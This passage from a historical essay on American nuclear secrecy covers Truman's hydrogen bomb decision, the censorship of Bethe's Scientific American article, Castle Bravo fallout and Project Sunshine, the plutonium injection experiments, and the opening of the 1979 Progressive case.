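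| Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 | military requirements and plans | for, without a crash program |
| Special committee | 3 | papers from their own departments | for a study of feasibility |

Thirty-nine people had a formal part in the decision, counting Truman and counting Lilienthal only once. Staff and consultants would raise the total, but some of them knew very little. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed the episode in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He found that George Kennan, the head of policy planning at the State Department, had worked on the question without knowing, or ever asking, how many atomic bombs the country had, how many it could make, or how powerful they were. Without those figures he could hardly judge what the Super would add. The Commission's staff wanted to know what the military would do with the weapon, but the Pentagon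 was slow to answer.

### The advisers' case and the replies

The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, though only a full test could prove that it worked. Once the ignition problem was solved, only the difficulty of delivery would limit the bomb's power, because the fuel was cheap and a designer could always add more. All eight members hoped the United States could avoid developing the bomb, but they disagreed about what the country should promise.

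Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super. They wrote that using it would mean deciding "to slaughter a vast number of civilians", and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also argued that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate against an attack with a Soviet Super. The country could set an example by not building the weapon, and so place "some limitations on the totality of war".

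Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi used stronger moral language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a weaker commitment. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge against the weapon, and would have made American restraint depend on the Soviet response. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States would very probably detect a test, and could retaliate with atomic bombs if another country cheated and used the weapon.

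The weakest part of the majority's case was its expectation that Stalin would follow an American example of restraint. Bundy admired Oppenheimer, but he could find no solid reason that either Oppenheimer or Conant ever gave for expecting this. Their objection to the Super was also recent. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi had all supported work on it from 1947 until the Soviet test.

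McMahon emphasized that change in his letter to Truman, a 5,000-word brief written in November with the help of his staff director, William Borden. He pointed out that the Commission's own plans had included a Super by about 1958 and that nobody in authority had protested. He also accused the opponents of contradicting themselves. He argued that if the Super could do no more than existing weapons, there was no reason to single it out, and if it was vastly more destructive, it had to be militarily decisive. By his calculation, matching one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would take 143 ordinary atomic bombs.

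The majority could have answered this argument by saying that if a weapon destroys far more than any military target covers, much of the extra damage falls on civilians. McMahon himself gave the areas of Moscow and Leningrad as only about 120 and 110 square miles. But he argued that the Super could also destroy scattered air bases, troops in the field and oil fields. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many small ones that did the same damage, and he cited the wartime raids on Hamburg and Tokyo, which had killed tens of thousands without nuclear weapons.

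McMahon and the commissioners also disagreed about how badly the Super would contaminate the atmosphere. The Commission warned that perhaps ten Supers might pollute it dangerously, while McMahon's informants had told him that the contamination would be no worse than from ordinary atomic bombs.

In a paper that State Department records date to November 23, 1949, the Joint Chiefs argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to, and that American restraint would not prevent others from building it. Teller had made a similar argument to Fermi in October 1945, writing that if the bomb was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years.

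Supporters and opponents of the Super both asked for more openness. The advisers recommended declassifying enough about it for a public statement of policy. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the five commissioners told Truman that public discussion was inescapable, necessary and desirable, and that the general principles were so well known that discussing them would reveal no secrets. McMahon wanted to take "the entire problem of the super to the people".

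None of the commissioners, however, proposed a public debate before the president decided. The three in the majority wanted Truman to announce that the United States would not develop the bomb, and Strauss and Dean wanted him to announce a program to develop it once secret diplomacy had failed. Henry Smyth, who voted with Lilienthal, came closest to proposing a debate first. He thought the decision "cannot and should not be secret" and that discussion would be more fruitful if it started from a refusal, which would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead.

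### A senator on television

On November 1, two days after the advisers finished their report, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado appeared on a televised debate called "Is there too much secrecy in our atomic program?" Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, argued that there was not. Michael Amrine, a science journalist, asked him why the government should not release information about reactors if the Soviets already knew how to build them. Johnson replied that the real top secret was that American scientists were trying to make "a superbomb" and wanted it to have a thousand times the effect of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. He then complained that scientists were anxious to give this secret away.

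Wellerstein considers whether Johnson made the remark deliberately to start a public debate, but thinks the transcript reads more like a rambling attempt to win an argument. Almost nobody noticed the remark until *The Washington Post* put it on its front page on November 18. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that day that Truman was "mad as hops". Truman demanded that the Joint Committee stop its leaks, and he appointed the special committee the next day.

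Newspapers could now report that the government was working on a bomb of roughly this size, and there was already published work on the physics. Nuclear strategy was not a forbidden subject either. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on that autumn's congressional hearings records that 36 witnesses testified in October about atomic weapons and national defense. But the advisers' report stayed secret, and they did not argue their case in public.

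Historians disagree about how much debate followed. In Wellerstein's account, people inside and outside the government gave their opinions from November 18 onward. Bundy finds near silence until the middle of January, when the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop and then James Reston of *The New York Times* published substantial articles, none of which took a side. Truman's complaints about the talk fit Wellerstein's version better. Even so, the public had about ten weeks between the *Post* story and the decision, and little serious reporting appeared until the last two.

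### Seven minutes with the president

The special committee met only twice. Its first meeting was so stormy that Acheson decided to negotiate with Lilienthal and Louis Johnson separately. Meanwhile, the Joint Chiefs' paper had gone straight to Truman. By January 19 he thought it "made good sense", and he told Acheson he wanted the committee's report soon because public discussion was spreading.

On January 31, 1950, the three men took Truman a two-page recommendation. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. He did not read the supporting analysis. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman cut short Lilienthal's attempt to explain his misgivings. Lilienthal recorded Truman as saying that they could have reconsidered the matter quietly if Senator Johnson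 had not made his remark, but that with so much talk in Congress and elsewhere, he had no alternative but to go ahead.

Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably pushed Truman into a decision. It very likely affected the timing, but the evidence that it changed the outcome is weaker. Truman had already come round to the Chiefs' view twelve days before the decision, and he may have blamed the senator's leak to soften Lilienthal's disappointment.

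The public announcement said only that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman ordered a study of whether the weapon was feasible and barred the release of any further official information about it without his approval. He also ordered a review of national objectives. The resulting report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, quotes the special committee's question of whether a feasibility program would prejudge more fundamental decisions.

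It did prejudge them. As a concession to Louis Johnson, Acheson had removed a paragraph from the committee's draft that explicitly left the decision on development open. In early March, before the review was finished, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort. The political scientist Warner Schilling subtitled his 1961 study of the episode, *The H-Bomb Decision*, "How to decide without actually choosing". The phrase fits because Truman took what looked like a small step and never held a separate discussion about the all-out effort.

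### The burning of *Scientific American*

The restrictions continued after the announcement. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in his 1954 *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that Truman had directed the advisers not to discuss their reasons. Bethe added that Oppenheimer would no longer talk to him about policy at all. Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reported that the Commission also ordered its scientists not to discuss even unclassified "technical aspects" of the bomb, because their remarks might seem to carry official approval.

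Bethe was free to write, and he wrote for *Scientific American*, which had begun a four-part series on the bomb. In the March 1950 issue, the physicist Louis Ridenour attacked the "bankruptcy of our secrecy policy". Bethe's April article explained the bomb's physics and asked the country to reconsider building it. He had circulated a draft among colleagues, and a copy reached the Commission. It telegraphed the magazine to stop publication, but the presses had already run off 3,000 copies.

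According to the historian Alfred McCoy, writing in Scientific American, the magazine's publisher, Gerard Piel, asked which passages were objectionable, and the Commission replied that even identifying them could compromise security. It eventually settled for deleting four technical paragraphs, which McCoy calls "ritual deletions". Piel's colleague Donald Miller then asked the security officers what to do with the printed copies. Miller suggested burning them, because somebody might piece shredded pages back together, and the officers agreed. On March 20 a Commission agent, Alvin Ryan, burned the copies and supervised the melting of the printing plates. MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish* describes a raid on the magazine's offices, but McCoy's less dramatic account is more detailed and probably more reliable.

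Piel worried that someone at the Commission would leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy, so he called *The New York Times* himself. The story ran on the front page on April 1. Piel said the deleted passages included information already in print, and the editors told reporters they had not considered any of it secret, according to *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*.

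The Commission had some reason to censor the article. A foreign physicist who found a dozen ideas about the Super in print might not know which were sound, and a former head of theory at Los Alamos could help him just by choosing among them. Norris Bradbury had raised a similar worry about the Pennsylvania physicists' book in 1946. But burning the magazine drew far more attention to the article than publishing it would have, and showed every reader that the missing paragraphs mattered.

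The censors left Bethe's moral argument alone. In the version published that April in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1950) wrote that one bomb could destroy almost all of greater New York, and argued that a war fought with such weapons would cost Americans the liberties they were fighting for. He also wrote that an atomic bomb would have to set off the hydrogen bomb, and that heavy hydrogen reacts quickly. The deletions took little from the public debate. The article was handicapped more by its timing, since it appeared two months after the decision.

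### Whether secrecy decided the outcome

The advisers' arguments took much longer to reach the public. Fragments came out in 1954, when the Commission held hearings on Oppenheimer's clearance and published the transcript. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quoted the majority's statement that "a super bomb should never be produced". Lilienthal's journals appeared in 1964, and Acheson's memoirs and the Commission's official history followed in 1969. The government declassified nearly all of the advisers' report in 1974. By 1982 Bundy could also draw on the State Department's published volumes of documents from 1949 and 1950.

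Secrecy narrowed the debate. Bundy's best evidence is the fate of the Fermi-Rabi proposal. He thinks one more discussion could have turned it into a ban on thermonuclear tests, which would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil and would have allowed theoretical work to continue. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain further. The Commission's memorandum did mention, in a single sentence, that two advisers favored refusing to build the bomb on condition of a Soviet pledge, so Bundy slightly overstates his case when he writes that nobody presented Truman with a different choice. Strauss and Dean had also proposed a secret approach to Moscow before any program began. But no official developed either idea into a plan, and neither government ever raised the subject with the other.

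Secrecy contributed to this in two ways. First, the advisers stayed silent, as the government had asked, while McMahon and his allies lobbied hard. Second, Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could force his decision, so he needed an answer in January whether or not the staff had finished. In a March 1950 talk, which William Laurence printed in *The Hell Bomb*, the physicist and former commissioner Robert Bacher complained that a citizen who tried to think about national security ran into "a high wall of secrecy".

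But Bundy also blames personal hostility, particularly between Lilienthal and Strauss, and a staff whose members kept to the agendas of their own agencies, and both problems could have arisen without secrecy.

It is much harder to show that an open debate would have led to a different choice. Eleven of the thirteen advisers and commissioners who gave a view in the secret debate recommended against proceeding. Truman had their papers and overruled them, so publicity could have helped their case only by changing the political pressure on him.

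That pressure would probably have favored the bomb. Wellerstein describes both Congress and the general public as extremely favorable to it, though he cites no poll. A survey from that winter could not show what people would have thought after reading the advisers' report, because they had never seen it. But the timing was very bad for the bomb's opponents. China had just fallen to the Communists, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied at Los Alamos, confessed four days before the decision. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article by the weapons physicist Herbert York, advocates were saying in private that renunciation would make the United States a second-class power at best. That argument would have been at least as effective in the congressional elections of 1950.

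Little in the Soviet record supports the opponents' case. Bundy, writing in 1982, found no evidence that Stalin's government hesitated. Andrei Sakharov, who joined the Soviet thermonuclear weapons program in 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example, but weaker evidence against a ban that the United States could have monitored from a distance, since American leaders could have found out whether Stalin had tested without having to trust him.

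York compared the American and Soviet tests and concluded that the United States could have waited until the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion, in 1953, and still had time to match it. Bundy finds this persuasive on technical grounds but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage of waiting. He believes Truman decided correctly, given the choice as his advisers framed it.

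A longer and more open discussion might still have led Truman to offer Moscow a test ban before going ahead. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, realized that the first full test would end any chance of preventing hydrogen bombs, and he pressed for something similar. He respected the secrecy rules and argued only in private. He took his case as far as Acheson, who would not try to stop the program. The United States exploded its first multimegaton device on November 1, 1952.

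## Nuclear fallout and radiation experiments on people

The hydrogen bomb tests that followed Truman's decision spread radioactive dust over people who had no part in them. A nuclear explosion close to the ground sucks up soil and coats it with radioactive atoms. The wind can carry this dust, called fallout, thousands of miles. Many of the atoms decay within days, but strontium-90 takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, and because it resembles calcium, it passes from grass to cows' milk to children's bones.

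Fallout was a matter of public health, but it also contained weapon data. The mix of atoms in the dust depends on the materials in the bomb, so a chemist with a sample can work out part of the design. The Atomic Energy Act made no exception for weapon data that a doctor might need.

The Commission decided what information to release and had a strong interest in that decision. It ran the tests, judged whether they were safe, and held most of the measurements that could have shown it was wrong. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* quotes at length a 1973 letter about the result from William Neuman, who directed the University of Rochester's atomic energy project, to Dixie Lee Ray, the Commission's last chair. Neuman wrote that the Eisenhower administration had told Lewis Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, to win public acceptance for the tests, and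 that the Commission's Division of Biology and Medicine had to persuade people that fallout was "good for them." The division expressed strontium contamination in "Sunshine Units." Neuman was writing years later and probably exaggerating for effect, but he had been the spokesman for a panel of Commission-connected experts at the 1959 congressional fallout hearings.

When ranchers blamed the Nevada tests for the deaths of their sheep, the Commission concluded that radiation had killed none of the animals and paid the ranchers nothing. The ranchers sued and lost. The judge in the case later ruled that the Commission had fraudulently suppressed evidence at the trial, but an appeals court overturned that ruling.

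### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a device called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed as a United Nations trust territory. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives the yield as 15 megatons, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Planners had expected 6 megatons. They thought they could leave people on the neighboring atolls because the full thermonuclear test of 1952 had produced fairly little local fallout. But Bravo exploded on the surface of a reef and threw up about ten million tons of pulverized coral.

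Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, received some of the heaviest fallout. American forces did not evacuate Rongelap and Utirik until two days after the test. The Archive counts 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen among the evacuees, while the Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Staff Comments on Allegations of Congressman Balos* gives the number of exposed Marshallese as 239. The fallout also reached 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* (*Lucky Dragon*). Later research estimated the crew's radiation exposure at 290 roentgens. The Commission's limit for its own staff was 3.9 roentgens.

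The government had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year. It could no longer control what the public knew after March 14, when the *Lucky Dragon* returned to port with a sick crew. Strauss claimed that the boat had been inside the danger area around the test site. It had been 14 miles outside, and the Navy had drawn the area to keep foreign observers away rather than to protect health. Officials also blamed a shift in the wind, an explanation that a 2013 Defense Department study rejected. At a press conference on March 31, however, Strauss alarmed the public by saying, accurately, that a hydrogen bomb could be large enough to "take out a city."

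The Commission published its first general account of the fallout on February 15, 1955, fifty weeks after the test. It disclosed that Bravo had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that survival there might have depended on prompt evacuation or shelter. Officials had understood well before then what such fallout could do to the United States. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) describes a 1954 model that laid Bravo's fallout over a map of the northeastern United States. Meanwhile, civil defense planners were preparing, in case of attack, to move city populations into the countryside, where the fallout could have killed them.

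The secrecy also affected medical care. American specialists offered to help treat the fishermen but would not tell their Japanese doctors what was in the ash. The Japanese, for their part, kept an American doctor away from most of the patients and released only small portions of the ash they had collected. Japan's Foreign Ministry explained that the patients were afraid of being used as "experimental material." The American embassy rejected this, but the fear had some basis, because a secret directive had already set up Project 4.1, a study of how people responded to Bravo's fallout.

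In May a Commission medical report warned that some of the fishermen might die. The government gave the Joint Committee a copy and asked it to keep it quiet, because publicity would have "unfavorable repercussions." In July a West Coast cannery found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo. Neither fact seems useful for designing a bomb.

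### What outsiders could measure

Japan had no atomic secrecy law, so Japanese chemists analyzed the ash from the boat and published the results. The ash contained uranium-237, which forms when very fast neutrons strike ordinary uranium. In 1955 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, inferred from the Japanese results that the bomb's fusion stage had set off further fission in a uranium casing. This explained why there was so much fallout and was also an important secret of the bomb's design.

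Ralph Lapp, another former Manhattan Project physicist, was more interested in the danger on the ground. He warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1954 that fallout had upset the country's civil defense plans. In February 1955 he published an estimate of the area that one bomb could contaminate, and the Commission published its own account the same month.

Detecting fallout did not require secret equipment. An Eastman Kodak researcher once noticed a batch of fogged film, traced its materials to Iowa, and deduced that the air had carried radiation there from an explosion. Measuring the danger to people far from a test was harder, and the Commission started with a large advantage. In 1953 it began a secret program, Project Sunshine, to measure strontium-90 in soil, food and human bones around the world. By the mid-1950s it had declassified the basic facts. J. Laurence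 Kulp and his colleagues at Columbia University published their bone measurements in *Science* in February 1957, and *The New York Times* reported that the study discounted the risk.

That May, Edward Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, reached a more worrying conclusion in the same journal. Without doing experiments or using secret data, he compared published figures on leukemia among Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs, X-ray patients and American radiologists. The risk seemed to rise in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a safe threshold.

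The Joint Committee, normally a reliable supporter of the atomic program, held public hearings on fallout from May 27 to June 7, 1957. Witnesses broadly agreed that any additional radiation would cause some genetic damage, but they disagreed about whether small doses caused leukemia or bone cancer. They also disagreed about how to describe the risk, since a tiny increase in each person's chance of cancer could mean thousands of deaths worldwide. No measurement could settle how many deaths a better weapon was worth, so citizens could accept all the Commission's figures and still reject its conclusion.

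Outsiders then began collecting their own data. In June 1957, Willard Libby, the commissioner who most often defended the tests in public, told the biochemist Herman Kalckar that measuring strontium-90 in children's milk teeth was a good idea. A citizens' committee in St. Louis started gathering teeth in 1958, and in 1961 it reported that strontium levels had risen in children born during the early 1950s.

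Secrecy mattered more for quantities that a citizens' committee could not measure, such as how long debris stayed in the stratosphere, which required high-altitude flights to determine. If the debris came down quickly, less of it would decay on the way, and more would land in the northern latitudes where most people lived. Atomic Energy Commission minutes record a proposal to declassify some figures on radioactivity in the stratosphere for use in an unclassified paper on fallout. In March 1959, Senator Clinton Anderson released a letter in which a Pentagon official reported that half the debris came down in about two years. Libby had been telling the public that it took at least five. So for some time, people had been debating the hazard using a number that part of the government had reason to think was wrong.

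The nuclear powers suspended testing in late 1958 and resumed in 1961. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear of fallout was only one cause, along with the Cuban missile crisis and worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. Kulp claimed in 1995 that Project Sunshine had provided the treaty's scientific basis, and the Commission's data were certainly important once they were public. But Japanese chemists and American critics had made fallout a public issue before the Commission was ready to discuss it. They could do so because fallout ended up on boats and in milk and teeth, and the Commission could not control who examined them.

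### The plutonium injections

Hospital patients had no comparable way to find out what government doctors had done to them. By April 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the Atomic Energy Commission had injected seventeen patients with plutonium to learn how the body retained and excreted it. The results helped set safety limits for workers, but nobody expected the injections to benefit the patients.

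Hymer Friedell, the wartime project's former deputy medical director, recommended in December 1946 that officials declassify a report on two of these patients in Chicago. He thought the current guide allowed them to release everything in it. The new Commission disagreed. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *The AEC's Reaction* quotes a declassification officer who wrote in February 1947 that the report's "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public, and that it could expose the experimenters and the government to "a devastating lawsuit." He thought the doctors had probably acted with the patients' consent, but the report did not mention it.

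On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood turned this reasoning into a general instruction. His memorandum, quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), asked officials to keep secret any document about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits." In July, Hoylande Young, the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory, reported that the directors of its biology and health divisions thought releasing the plutonium reports would not harm the national interest. The Commission still refused, on the grounds that the doctors had given the plutonium for no therapeutic reason.

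Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, also wrote letters that April and November setting conditions for future experiments. There had to be some hope of helping the patient, and the patient had to agree. The November letter used the phrase "informed consent", which was then unusual. But the Commission applied the same conditions when it decided which past experiments to declassify, so it kept the ones that violated them secret and did not tell those patients what had happened to them.

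Until at least April 1949, public relations and insurance officials reviewed medical papers before the Commission declassified them. The insurance branch worried that one report "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees. Albert Holland, the Commission's acting medical adviser, proposed that a medical document be unclassified only if, among other things, it would not cause "mass hysteria" or claims against the Commission. Harold Hodge, a pharmacologist at Rochester, protested that a chapter under review contained no human experiments unless measuring a man's height counted as one. The Advisory Committee notes that during the same period the Commission publicly professed that secrecy in science should be limited to national security.

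Under the born-secret rule, these officials could keep the Chicago report classified by declining to release it, without finding a security reason. The Advisory Committee found that information "born secret" often stayed secret. In 1950 Wright Langham, a Los Alamos scientist, and the Rochester doctors wrote a full report on the injections. The report became the basis for widespread safety procedures for handling plutonium, but the public could not obtain it until 1971.

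### What the Advisory Committee found

Most Americans first heard of the experiments in late 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome identified some of the plutonium patients in *The Albuquerque Tribune*. President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments the following January. According to its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, the committee had fourteen members from outside the government, including experts in medicine, ethics, history and law. Between April 1994 and July 1995 it held sixteen public meetings and heard more than 200 witnesses. Clinton ordered agencies to give it any relevant document, secret or not, and its staff went through hundreds of thousands of them.

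The committee identified nearly 4,000 experiments that the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. It could find only fragments of information about most of them, usually without the subjects' names or doses, so it studied eight categories of cases in detail. Most of the experiments used radioactive tracers, in amounts similar to those used in research today, and probably did no physical harm to the adults involved. Some tracer studies on children raised the children's lifetime risk of thyroid cancer by an amount that would now be unacceptable. The committee also counted several hundred occasions on which the government had deliberately released radiation into the environment for research, compared with the thirteen that the General Accounting Office knew of in late 1993.

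Secrecy was less extensive than the headlines suggested. Many of the experiments had appeared in medical journals, and after about 1950 officials rarely classified the existence of research on human subjects. In 1955 the Commission's medical advisers heard that less than 5 percent of its medical program was classified. But officials could mislead people without classifying anything. In April 1953 Argonne told a member of the public, "We do not conduct experiments on human beings", although the Commission was openly promoting its supply of radioactive isotopes for such experiments.

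The committee thought the greatest harm might be the distrust that the secrecy had created. American Institute of Physics' *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes its judgment that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and later dishonesty. This may be true of the tracer studies and most of the releases, but it cannot be true of the uranium miners the committee also investigated, at least several hundred of whom died of lung cancer. The government studied the miners' health but did not adequately warn them or require ventilation in the mines.

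### Weapon secrets and embarrassing facts

The surviving documents often include officials' reasons for withholding information, so it is possible to tell whether they were protecting a weapon or the program's reputation.

| Information withheld | Connection with weapon design | Other reasons in the documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composition of the Bravo ash, 1954 | Direct | None cited |
| Results of a Pacific radioactivity survey, 1955 | Direct | Fear of contaminated fish in Japan; embarrassment |
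| Medical report on the Japanese fishermen, 1954 | Slight at most | Bad publicity |
| Purpose of collecting human bones, from 1953 | Participants could not reconstruct one in 1995 | Public relations |
| Animal experiments at bomb tests, 1952 | None cited | Opposition to vivisection |
| Plutonium injection reports, 1947 | None, according to Argonne's directors | Lawsuits and public opinion |

In a February 1955 letter to Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, Libby explained that the results of the Pacific survey would be Restricted Data because they could reveal weapon information. The survey itself was not Restricted Data, but the government had used ordinary classification to keep its purpose secret, partly to avoid reviving Japanese fears about fish. Without Libby's letter, an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether the secrecy was meant to protect weapon information or to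 avoid public alarm.

Officials wanted bone samples from several continents, including the bones of stillborn infants, and gave a cover story to the doctors who supplied them. The Deseret News reported that researchers also collected milk from animals and urine from people downwind of tests in what they called "nutritional studies". Kulp told the Advisory Committee that, as far as he could remember, his group had obtained all its samples legally. Some participants in the program reasoned that they had not really deceived anyone, because what they said was partly true.

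Defenders of the secrecy were right that fallout data could reveal how the weapons worked, as Rotblat showed with the uranium-237. The Soviet Union wanted the same information. Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that after the American test of November 1952 he and a colleague collected boxes of fresh snow, hoping to find debris from the test, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrate down the drain. But a foreign government could search for debris without the Commission's help, as the United States had done when it detected the first Soviet test. The argument for secrecy also applies mainly to the detailed composition of the debris. Civil defense planners and parents needed maps of the contaminated area and figures for strontium in milk, which reveal much less about how to build a bomb.

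The other defense was that public alarm could end tests the country needed. In April 1954, after India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the Soviet Union could use a moratorium to catch up and then break it. The Advisory Committee acknowledges that some officials may sincerely have believed that hostile public opinion itself endangered national security. Public alarm did help end testing in the atmosphere. But the United States moved its tests underground and carried out more of them after the 1963 treaty than before it, so it lost much less than the Chiefs had feared.

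Even if public alarm had ended all testing, the argument would have been a poor reason for secrecy. The public was trying to decide whether the tests were worth the risk, and officials who withheld evidence because it might turn people against the tests were making that decision for them. The Advisory Committee warned that such reasoning can limit disclosure of "precisely those matters that most affect us all."

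### Disclosure and compensation

The Japanese received money first. Japan had a government that could negotiate and a press that was reporting the story every day. In January 1955, ten months after the *Lucky Dragon* came home, the United States paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests. One of the ship's crew, Aikichi Kuboyama, had died the previous September, and his widow received about $2,800.

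In April 1954 representatives of the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the nuclear tests, or at least to require better precautions and compensation. The United States replied that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the inhabitants' general health. The people of Rongelap returned in 1957 to an atoll that was still seriously contaminated, and in 1985 more than 300 of them left on a Greenpeace ship. The victims of the Bravo test received no compensation until the mid-1960s, and a trust fund for the Marshall Islands followed two decades later.

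Americans waited even longer for compensation. In 1990 Congress created a program to pay uranium miners and people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests. The program did not cover people downwind of the first atomic test, held in New Mexico in 1945, until 2025. The Advisory Committee recommended individual apologies and payments where officials had hidden information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits and so kept people from seeking redress. Clinton apologized in October 1995. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of twelve people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium about half a century earlier, and nearly all of the twelve had died by then.

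Most of this late disclosure depended on one energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary. On December 7, 1993, she announced an Openness Initiative "to lift the veil of Cold War secrecy", according to a National Academies review of the Department of Energy's classification policy. The same day she revealed 204 previously unannounced nuclear tests. Her motives were practical as well as principled. The department explained in its guide to the program that its essential missions were in jeopardy unless it could operate in an environment of trust.

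Some of the openness did not last. After Congress passed an amendment on the subject in 1999, officials withdrew and reclassified documents on the Marshall Islands tests that the department had released in the 1990s. A large online collection of similar documents disappeared in the fall of 2013, though Wellerstein later reconstructed it. The government can still conduct classified research on human subjects. The Black Vault's *From Blue Dragon to Woodstock* (2026) reports that in March 2019 the website asked the department for information about its classified projects, and that the department released a one-page list on January 22, 2026.

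## The Progressive case of 1979 and whether nuclear secrets could be kept

In 1950 *Scientific American* cut four paragraphs from Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb after the Atomic Energy Commission objected, and the dispute never reached a court. In March 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, refused to make similar cuts to an article that its editors said came entirely from public information. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and a court order blocked publication for six months.

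### Morland's article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, wrote "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) quoted him as saying that the information belonged in public "so that ordinary citizens may have informed opinions about nuclear weapons." Morland's editor, Erwin Knoll, also wanted publication to show that the country's security did not lie in "an oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy".

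*AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, says that Morland read published material and interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. The interviews complicate the claim that he used only public facts, because people who know the answer can steer a questioner without telling him anything secret. William Parsons suspected that this had happened with the Pennsylvania physicists' book.

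On February 27, 1979, the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The department could not do that without revealing secrets. Its reviewers concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. On March 2 an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, met the editors and offered to help them rewrite the secret portions so that the rest could appear. Five days later the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued the next day. The judge in Madison stepped aside, and on March 9 Warren, who sat in Milwaukee, issued a temporary restraining order.

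Both sides then filed affidavits from physicists, and *The Progressive* later printed extracts from them in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. One expert found that a reader could work out everything in the article from well-known physical principles, while another thought it more comprehensive and accurate than anything yet published. Bethe swore for the government that the article's main concepts were not in the public literature, but Theodore Postol, a physicist helping the defense, cited Bethe's 1950 article as a public source.

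Warren considered appointing independent experts to advise him but concluded that they would only add more conflicting opinions, so he judged for himself what physicists could find in print.

### The case for an injunction

The Supreme Court had set the standard in 1971, when the Nixon administration tried and failed to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Court held that there is a heavy presumption that any prior restraint is unconstitutional. The justices did not agree on what would overcome the presumption, but lawyers often cite Justice Potter Stewart, who asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The usual example of a permissible restraint comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Court said that a government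 might stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

On March 26 Warren ruled that the article met this test and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that would last until trial. He thought the Pentagon Papers were different because they were three to twenty years old and the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment. The article described a working weapon, and Congress had passed a statute against disclosing such information. He compared publication to revealing troop movements.

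The troopship comparison is weak. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. He accepted that a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and a talented team, and wrote that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." He feared that the article might save a "medium size nation" from pursuing dead ends. In his findings of March 28, he wrote that publication "could materially reduce the time" some countries would need, but a few paragraphs later that it "will" cause direct and immediate damage. Helping a country finish a project of many years somewhat sooner may be very bad, but the harm is neither certain nor immediate in the way that an attack on a troopship is.

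The difference between the two possible mistakes, which he called a "disparity of risk", seems to have persuaded him. A later court could correct him if he wrongly stopped the article, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about thermonuclear war. This is a serious argument, and most people in his position would probably feel its force. But it depends on the size of the feared harm and hardly at all on its probability. A government can describe almost any weapon secret in these terms, so the argument leaves very little of the presumption against prior restraint.

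### Combining public facts

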